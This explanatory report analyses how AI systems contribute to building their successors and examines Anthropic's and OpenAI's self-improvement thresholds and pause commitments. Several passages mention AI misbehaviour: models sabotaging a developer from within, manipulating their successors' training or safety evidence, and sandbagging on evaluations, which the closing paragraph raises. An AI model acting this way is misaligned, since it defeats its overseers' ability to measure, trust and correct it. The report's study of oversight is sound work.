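# Limits on AI Systems' Contributions to Training More Capable AI

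## How AI systems help build their successors, and what a limit must specify

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their existing AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, produce training data, run experiments and sometimes design them. This use of AI in AI research and development is called AI R&D automation. If each generation of AI helps build a better one, the process becomes a loop known as recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good described it in 1965, predicting that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained theoretical for over half a century, as Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. Several companies now pursue it openly, and scientists, company executives and legislators have proposed ways to limit it.

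AI already takes part in most stages of AI research, so a workable limit must specify which contributions it restricts, how much of each it allows, and how to tell when that amount has been exceeded.

### How a frontier model comes about

To make a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, a company runs many small experiments and a few very large ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggests new ideas. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the same work into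 more than sixty tasks, including maintaining the computing clusters.

AI systems contribute most by writing code. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. It also describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

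An older model can shape what a newer one learns by helping to prepare its training data. Companies train models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with built-in scoring. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an employee of a frontier company using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than one person could build alone. Models also filter training data and grade solutions at a scale no human staff could match.

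The clearest example of AI designing methods comes from safety research. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they narrowed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

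### Self-improvement by degrees

People took part in all three cases, and none involved a program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can together produce recursive improvement. It argues that anyone claiming a more autonomous version must state how much human involvement remains, and where.

Epoch AI rates AI involvement in each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. A company could score 4 for debugging and 1 for choosing research directions, so one overall score can hide differences between tasks. OpenAI uses two job titles instead of a scale. Fortune (2026) reports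 that OpenAI said in September 2026 it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it wants an automated researcher that could set its own questions with less supervision.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is used for this whole range, which explains some contradictory claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote as Anthropic's chief executive that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A month later, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI R&D was "not yet". The two claims are compatible if Amodei means a loop that still includes people and Epoch AI means one that runs without them. The second is usually called "full" recursive self-improvement.

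### Whether the loop speeds up

When AI systems help build their successors, progress does not necessarily accelerate. Improvements in choosing experiments may contribute a lot to the next system, while improvements in translation contribute little. Even then, research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the research gain from each cycle with the rise in difficulty, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If a new model makes a laboratory 20% more productive but the next improvement of the same size takes 30% more work, the number is below one and the gains die away. If the two figures are reversed, the gains compound. The point at which gains start to compound depends on the whole research system and does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence, so a test of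 what a model can do might miss it.

Toner and colleagues found that experts carry quite different pictures of what comes next:

- AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, each bottleneck gives way in turn, and the boost to productivity goes from 20% to tenfold and far beyond.
- Automation spreads just as widely, but the returns are too small to drive further gains and capabilities level off.
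- The tasks that AI cannot do set the pace for everything else. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it: once Claude was producing more code, human review became the bottleneck.
- People keep discovering new kinds of work that only they can do, and remain central even if progress is fast.

The workshop did not settle which picture is right. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle it in advance either, since each camp can readily explain evidence that seems to contradict its view. This matters for choosing a numerical limit, because the same degree of automation would be alarming in the first picture and fairly harmless in the third.

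### The case for a limit and the case against

Two worries motivate the proposals. The first is that faster advances in AI capabilities would give researchers, companies and governments less time to notice a dangerous ability, build safeguards and agree on rules, and most institutions will not speed up to match. The second is that people will lose track of the research process. Chan and colleagues call this the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more output to check and leaving fewer people with the hands-on knowledge to check it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of work will overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot follow. They cite Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI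 researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

Using AI agents for AI research also has benefits, including for safety research. The experiment on weak supervisors was safety work, and it went faster because agents did it. Chan and colleagues add that AI agents leave extensive logs, that companies can monitor them continuously in a way nobody would accept for human staff, and that automating routine tasks could free researchers to do more checking. It could equally free them to do more capabilities research, meaning work intended to make future models more able. Chan and colleagues also suggest that safety may lag because it is harder to measure than capability, particularly if a system hides its misbehaviour. Conitzer is sceptical of fully automating the study of alignment, which is the problem of getting AI to pursue what humans intend. Building the automated researcher would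 then be the last alignment work people do, and he doubts they would do it well today.

Amodei argues for slowing down because he thinks an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but current models do show how things go wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also urges caution, but in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) he says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other AI. Anthropic concedes that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.

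The AI researcher Jeremy Howard raises a further objection, about power, in a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces. He complains that a leading laboratory pulls further ahead of everyone else when it reserves its best model for its own frontier research. He would rather open up self-improvement than slow it down. His complaint counts against rules that bind only outsiders, but much less against a rule that stops the leading laboratory from using its own best model.

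### Why a plain ban fails as a definition

The simplest limit is a prohibition. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together scientists from China and the West. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported.

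On an ordinary day at an AI company, an engineer might ask a coding agent to make the next model's training code run faster, glance at the change and accept it. Does that count as an AI improving itself?

The statement extends "improve" to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it covers building a successor as well as improving the model itself. Faster code doesn't itself create a system, but it lets the company train a larger model on the same chips, or the same model sooner. The ban would miss much of what AI now does for its successors if it left out such contributions, but once they are included, it is hard to know where to stop. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and note that a broad reading could include even the routine optimisations of a compiler,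 the software that turns code into machine instructions.

An engineer who clicks accept has formally approved the model's work, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says that staff now have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one wrote. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. The judge formally decides, but may rarely go against the label. It is also unclear whether the approval has to cover one change to the code, a whole experiment, or the training run that combines hundreds of such changes.

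A rule against AI systems improving AI without human assistance must define "assistance". The engineer typed a request, and in the experiment on weak supervisors, people supplied a problem and a scoring rubric. Conitzer asks about a process in which people only supply more hardware. If supplying hardware counts as assistance, almost no loop could ever break the rule, but if people must do a substantial part of the design, some work at today's companies already breaks it.

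The statement's verb is also ambiguous, because the statement forbids an ability while its conditions describe an act. A model that could build its successor but has never tried might or might not be in breach. The signatories stated an aim and left the definition for later, but they called for methods to make their red lines testable before the danger arrived, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

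### The five parts of a limit

Anthropic observes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. More generally, a limit must specify the quantity to be measured, the value at which the limit applies, whether it takes effect before or after the feared acceleration, what must then happen, and who verifies it.

A rule that Anthropic adopted in November 2026 illustrates what a limit must specify. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces its wording. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The quantity is time since the end of training, and the value is 14 days. The rule applies without anyone having to show that research has sped up. It delays only this use of the new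 model, and all other work continues. The wording does not specify who verifies compliance, but Anthropic has separately agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, whose job includes checking that the company keeps its commitments.

A limit can have all its parts and still be weak. Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from the dangerous level. At 14 days per generation, the rule would then delay reaching that level by twelve weeks at most.

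### What a limit could measure

Of the five parts, the choice of quantity does most to determine the rest. The candidates fall into five groups.

| Quantity | Example of a limit | When it gives warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Extra safeguards once a model can do a researcher's job | Before | Tests favour tidy tasks with clear answers |
| What people use it for | No capabilities research with a new model for a fixed time | Before | The same work can serve safety, products and capabilities |
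| What goes into research | A ceiling on computing power for capabilities research | Before | Better methods get more out of the same resources |
| What comes out | Action once progress runs at twice its earlier pace | After | The acceleration has already happened |
| What humans still understand | Work stops if the people responsible cannot explain it | During | People may understand a process that is still too fast |

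Leading indicators change before the acceleration, which leaves time to act, but they can raise false alarms because a model may pass every test of research skill without speeding anything up. Lagging indicators change only afterwards, so they provide better evidence but leave less time to act. Some could come very late. Toner and colleagues warn that companies might sideline their human researchers before any change showed up in hiring and firing.

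The groups also address different concerns. A ceiling on computing power addresses the speed of AI development but not whether people understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which staff explain their work to an independent examiner without AI help. These audits address understanding, though they may also slow development. Chan and colleagues expect no single measure to track automation or its effects perfectly and recommend using several together.

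The more exactly a rule defines its threshold, the less closely that threshold matches the danger it is meant to prevent. Field and colleagues call this the specification problem. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a company can exceed it harmlessly or stay below it while research accelerates by some other route. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well enough, but nobody can measure it. Partly for this reason, the researchers they interviewed were split on red lines, while almost all of them favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far automation has gone. Reporting avoids the need to pick a number in advance, but leaves open what anyone would have to do if the reports became alarming.

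## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic has spent two years trying to define a measurable threshold that also matches the danger. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that lists levels of AI capability and the precautions the company plans to take at each. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In November 2026 it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

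### How the wording changed

The 2023 policy had a threshold for models able to replicate and adapt on their own, but none for AI research. In October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing but no automatic safeguards. It also added a threshold for systems that could "significantly advance AI development". Anthropic feared that AI would advance too fast for it to evaluate, and it thought automated AI research might give early warning of automation in other fields.

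Anthropic split this threshold into two levels in March 2025. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), a model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. It reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". A test can in principle settle whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, but whether it would speed up a whole company also depends on the staff, the computing power and how many easy discoveries remain. Anthropic first used a simpler test, and considered both levels ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

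In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company would act once it judged one of its models able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) then gave two ways to cross the threshold:

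- Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Anthropic could "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI help. It also had to be plausible that automated research accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

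The first route is much more demanding than the 2025 level it resembles, because the models must replace the entire research staff, not just one junior employee.

Version 3.4 narrowed the second route in July. Progress must now be double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI help, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible. Anthropic said it wants to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

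### What a doubled pace would mean

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. Suppose a company trains this year's model with three times as much computing power as last year's, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. This is equivalent to using last year's methods with nine times the computing power. Anthropic uses these figures to explain what it means by doubling. Two years at that rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company moving at double the rate would achieve that gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain.

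AI researchers can improve algorithms much sooner than they can add chips and data centres. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithmic efficiency must improve 27-fold for a combined gain of 81-fold. Doubling the overall pace would therefore require three years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers' productivity might have to rise even more, since, as Anthropic notes, doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A company whose researchers all doubled their output with AI could therefore remain well short of the threshold.

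The July revision changes whether the threshold is met when progress would otherwise slow down. Suppose that easy discoveries run out and yearly gains would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI assistance keeps them at 9-fold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the pace compared with no AI assistance. This meets the doubling condition in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, the trend may well continue without speeding up.

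The threshold is a sensible way to detect a runaway loop, but it doesn't address the other worry about automation, that people will lose track of the research. In the example, AI supplies half of the progress and human staff may understand far less of the work than before, yet the threshold does not apply.

### What crossing the threshold requires

| Version | Threshold | Anthropic's planned response |
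|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Automating an entry-level researcher's work | Protection against theft of the model by non-state attackers, and a written case on misalignment |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Dramatic acceleration of effective scaling | At least protection against theft by state-level attackers, and probably a written case too |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Doubled pace of progress or, from 3.1, replacement of the research staff | Ambitious security research, logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better tests of safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |

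The written case in version 2.1 was an early form of safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. This was probably the more important requirement for the lower threshold. Anthropic noted in a May 2025 revision that the main danger at that level was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and protecting a model from theft does little to prevent such sabotage.

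In the 2026 versions, Anthropic moved misalignment to a separate threshold, which covers AI systems with enough access inside a company to manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. The acceleration threshold kept a broader set of measures. The most relevant is a state Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. This could help staff keep track of automated research, although another AI system would read most of the logs.

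Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. At this threshold, it says, a developer should make a strong argument that neither outsiders nor insiders, including the chief executive, can cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may be producing much of the evidence for this argument and could manipulate it. Claude already has some part in this work, as the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the assessment.

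None of the measures listed for the threshold forbids using a model for AI research. The closest is the recommendation that companies restrict how employees use internal models, but this is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse by insiders, and ordinary capabilities research could continue. The threshold therefore measures the pace of progress without limiting it, and a company that adopted every measure on the list could still double its pace more than once.

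### The withdrawn pledge to pause

Before 2026, the policy could have stopped development indirectly. Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" if its safeguards could not keep the risk acceptable. If a model was ready before the safeguards were, Anthropic had to delay the model, whatever other companies were doing.

Anthropic withdrew that promise in version 3.0. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a careful company that paused alone might make the world less safe. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless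 of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to on its own.

Anthropic replaced its general promise to delay with two narrower ones. First, if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match them, and will delay development until it does.

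Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would be hardest to keep and might be most needed. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. In version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but outsiders can't hold it to this because it isn't a commitment.

Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed weaker commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Critics reply that advocates promoted such policies because a conditional pause could win support from people who would never accept an immediate one. If a company can drop its commitment when the condition is nearly met, the commitment those people supported meant very little. The dispute depends largely on whether a pause by Anthropic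 alone would have made the world less safe. Anthropic presented this as a likely future problem but did not show that it had happened.

In exchange, Anthropic mostly offers disclosure. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new risk reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the industry unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. If it justifies proceeding partly by comparing itself with competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in governing the company, must approve the report. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing for its stock market listing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

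### How Anthropic judged its own models

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. To make less depend on that judgement, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. The report gave the public an analysis much like the one the threshold would have required. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, removed the threshold.

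In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed its revised threshold for the pace of progress. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then.

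*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) documents two changes in the wording of Anthropic's stock market filings in about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

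A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card, or safety and capability report, for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination on the company's news or policy pages, so the main public record of it is a prospectus. Companies write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which gives them a reason to disclose a danger before they are certain of it.

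### Whether expectation gives earlier warning

A threshold that includes expectations can in principle give earlier warning than one based only on observed progress. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which change only after progress has sped up. Anthropic has also admitted that it previously missed an acceleration, which suggests that waiting for observed results would be too slow.

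If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, its determination came almost four months late. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not. If they are right, the warning may have come early, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

The policy also sets no time limit on "expect". Anyone who believes that AI will eventually take over AI research expects progress to double at some point. Anthropic evidently means sooner than that, but without a stated period, such as the next year or the next two models, it can decide how close the doubling must be before the threshold applies. Two companies with identical forecasts could reach opposite conclusions, and so could one company at different times.

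Outsiders cannot check the forecast either. In the filing, Anthropic does not name the models it has in mind or say how large it expects the speed-up to be or when it expects it. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. Anthropic's reason is that the details could speed up its competitors, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. It could still publish a figure and a date without explaining the research behind them, so that outsiders could later compare the forecast with the result.

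Even then, if Anthropic expects a doubling and slows down in response, the doubling may never appear in its data, which would make the forecast look wrong. A company could then cite its successful restraint as evidence that the restraint was unnecessary. A rule triggered by a forecast must therefore also specify what would show that the danger has passed.

### What followed the determination

Anthropic had already carried out some of the measures the policy lists for this threshold. By April 2026 it had launched its ambitious security projects, and it was already publishing risk reports. It had also finished the work on testing safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The system was meant to match or outperform the hundreds of outsiders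 who search for jailbreaks in return for rewards. It targets the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Those filters matter more when capabilities advance quickly, but improving them neither slows the advance nor helps people understand it.

Some of the policy's firmer obligations may not apply yet. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. In November it concluded that its overall progress had met the threshold but that its newest model had not. On a literal reading, Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold without having a model that requires the review. Its promise to delay if it is in the lead does cover models it will "imminently" develop, but applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

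On 10 November, the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". By then, it had limited two models' ability to help with AI research. Yang (杨, 2026), in *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*, reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that Anthropic deliberately kept two skills at roughly the level of an earlier model, Opus 5.5, while training Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Claude Fable 5.2. The skills were improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently AI chips run.

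This limits what the models can do, so in principle it works whatever an employee asks for. But it is narrow. Anthropic said it did not affect related abilities, including agentic coding, and AI currently contributes most to AI research by writing code. Yang cautions that a release announcement cannot show whether the restriction works or whether it slows research overall.

The determination also drew criticism. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Mowshowitz had already interpreted the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals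 without it. If that interpretation is right, investors are buying shares in a company whose plan depends on the outcome that the threshold treats as dangerous, and the managers who decide whether the company has crossed the threshold also have to deliver that outcome.

Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Anthropic went somewhat further than he expected. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed its next large training run and adopted the 14-day wait for new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as voluntary steps towards principles Amodei wants in legislation. The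 Responsible Scaling Policy required none of them. The pause on releases affects customers but not Anthropic's own researchers, whose use of an unreleased model is what speeds up the development of its successor.

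## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement

OpenAI still promises that if one of its models speeds up AI research enough, the company will halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic has withdrawn a similar promise. OpenAI makes its promise in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework again, but its *Path to Astra*, a September announcement about a new model, still linked to the April 2025 version.

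The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI defines a level called High and a more dangerous one called Critical. Until 2025, OpenAI grouped self-improvement with other forms of model autonomy. It made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse.

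### What the two levels mean

A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what the same researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI treats this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate.

A model reaches Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model produces a generation of progress "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed.

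Either indicator could apply without the other. A superhuman research agent might not speed up progress fivefold if the company lacked the computing power to test the agent's ideas. The lagging indicator could also apply while people still did some of the research, if progress reached five times the 2024 pace.

### What each level requires

When a model reaches High for self-improvement, the only specific measures OpenAI requires are security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the model. It asks for more at High for cyber capability, including safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. The difference is odd, since a model that works as an engineer for every researcher is by definition in large-scale internal use. OpenAI partly fills the gap elsewhere in the framework by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to High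 capability in any category.

At the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework describes the High security standard over two pages but contains no Critical security standard.

The scope of "further development" is also unclear. OpenAI says that Critical capabilities require safeguards during the development of "the covered system", which suggests that the halt applies to the model that crossed the threshold. On this reading, OpenAI would have to stop training that model, but its staff could perhaps keep using it to build the next one, which is how a self-improving model speeds up AI development. On a broader reading, OpenAI would have to stop all frontier development.

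OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached either level. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more cautious than the rival. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay also depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI's halt applies unless OpenAI invokes this exception.

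### How much progress five times the pace allows

At five times the 2024 pace, each month brings as much progress as five months did in 2024. The lagging indicator applies only once that pace has lasted for "several months", so a lot of progress can occur before it applies. How much depends on what "several" means and on how the company reached that speed.

| Pace relative to 2024 | Time until the threshold applies | Progress by then, in months at the 2024 pace |
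|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 5 times and stays there; "several" means three months | 3 months | 15 |
| Jumps to 5 times and stays there; "several" means six months | 6 months | 30 |
| 5 times for three months, then 10 times for three months | 6 months | 45 |
| Rises steadily from 1 to 5 times over a year, then stays at 5 for six months | 18 months | 66 |

In OpenAI's own example, a model generation takes four weeks at five times the 2024 pace, so it took about twenty weeks in 2024. At the faster pace, OpenAI could complete three generations in three months, or six in six months, before it had to stop. A company could also make four years of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, every year indefinitely without meeting the lagging indicator.

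OpenAI measures the speed-up against a fixed year, whereas Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. The fixed baseline is simpler, but OpenAI still has to decide how much of the acceleration the model caused, because more chips and staff also shorten the time between generations.

### The May 2026 critique

A May 2026 essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold applies too late. It takes "several" months to mean six and assumes that the pace of progress jumps to five times the 2024 level and then stops rising. Even on these generous assumptions, it estimates that roughly three years of progress at the 2024 pace would accumulate before the threshold was met. The calculation gives two and a half years, but it leaves out progress made while the pace is rising. The essay notes that Anthropic instead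 set its threshold at a doubling of the pace. It also says OpenAI's leading indicator comes too late to be useful, because a model that meets it can already do AI research better than the best humans.

The essay also argues that OpenAI has not defined its terms. The framework does not explain how to recognise a generational improvement, how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or how to test for a superhuman research scientist. This is awkward because OpenAI lists measurability among its five criteria for tracking a capability.

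Even with better definitions, the measurements would be rough. According to the essay, the best-measured trend is the efficiency of pre-training algorithms, which Epoch AI estimates doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. Many recent gains came from later stages, where measurement is worse. The essay concludes that a fivefold acceleration lasting several months might fall within the margin of error. That conclusion seems too strong for pre-training, where the high end of the range is about three times the low end. Some of the error would also cancel out if OpenAI measured both periods the same way.

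The third complaint is that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside organisations tested biological and cyber capabilities, and another, Apollo, tested for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in evaluations). The essay found no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

As a replacement, it proposes that OpenAI halt once a model's METR time horizon passes two months, as determined by an independent body. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Two months is roughly how long the essay supposes a good researcher would need, without AI help, to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The essay calls the number somewhat arbitrary and puts more weight on OpenAI committing to one in advance. The horizon was then doubling about every 3.5 months, which the essay says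 would hopefully leave around two years to prepare.

This would be easier to enforce and would probably apply earlier. But it would be expensive to measure, because METR would need many tasks that take skilled people two months each. A model could also exceed the limit by completing long, well-defined software projects without being very good at deciding what to research.

The proposal therefore has the specification problem that Field and colleagues described, in which a more concrete red line matches the danger less closely. "Fully automated AI R&D" matches the danger most closely, but nobody has a test for it. A fivefold pace is measurable in principle, but a company could stay at four times the 2024 pace without reaching it. The two-month horizon is the most concrete of the three, but it measures something that may not speed up research.

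Most of the interviewees favoured more transparency, which could address part of the critique without a new threshold. If OpenAI published when it completed each generation of models and how it judged the generations equivalent, outsiders could calculate the acceleration.

### In defence of a lagging indicator

A high score on a test of research skill could be a false alarm, and halting development in response would set OpenAI back a great deal. A false alarm is much less likely once new generations of models have arrived five times faster for several months. Requiring the pace to last also guards against mistaking one unexpected discovery, which brings a single generation forward, for a lasting speedup.

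A lagging indicator can also catch things that tests miss. Thousands of mediocre agents working alongside people might speed up research even if no single model was close to being a superhuman scientist. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of its research ability, but it would be much harder for it to hide how soon its successor was ready.

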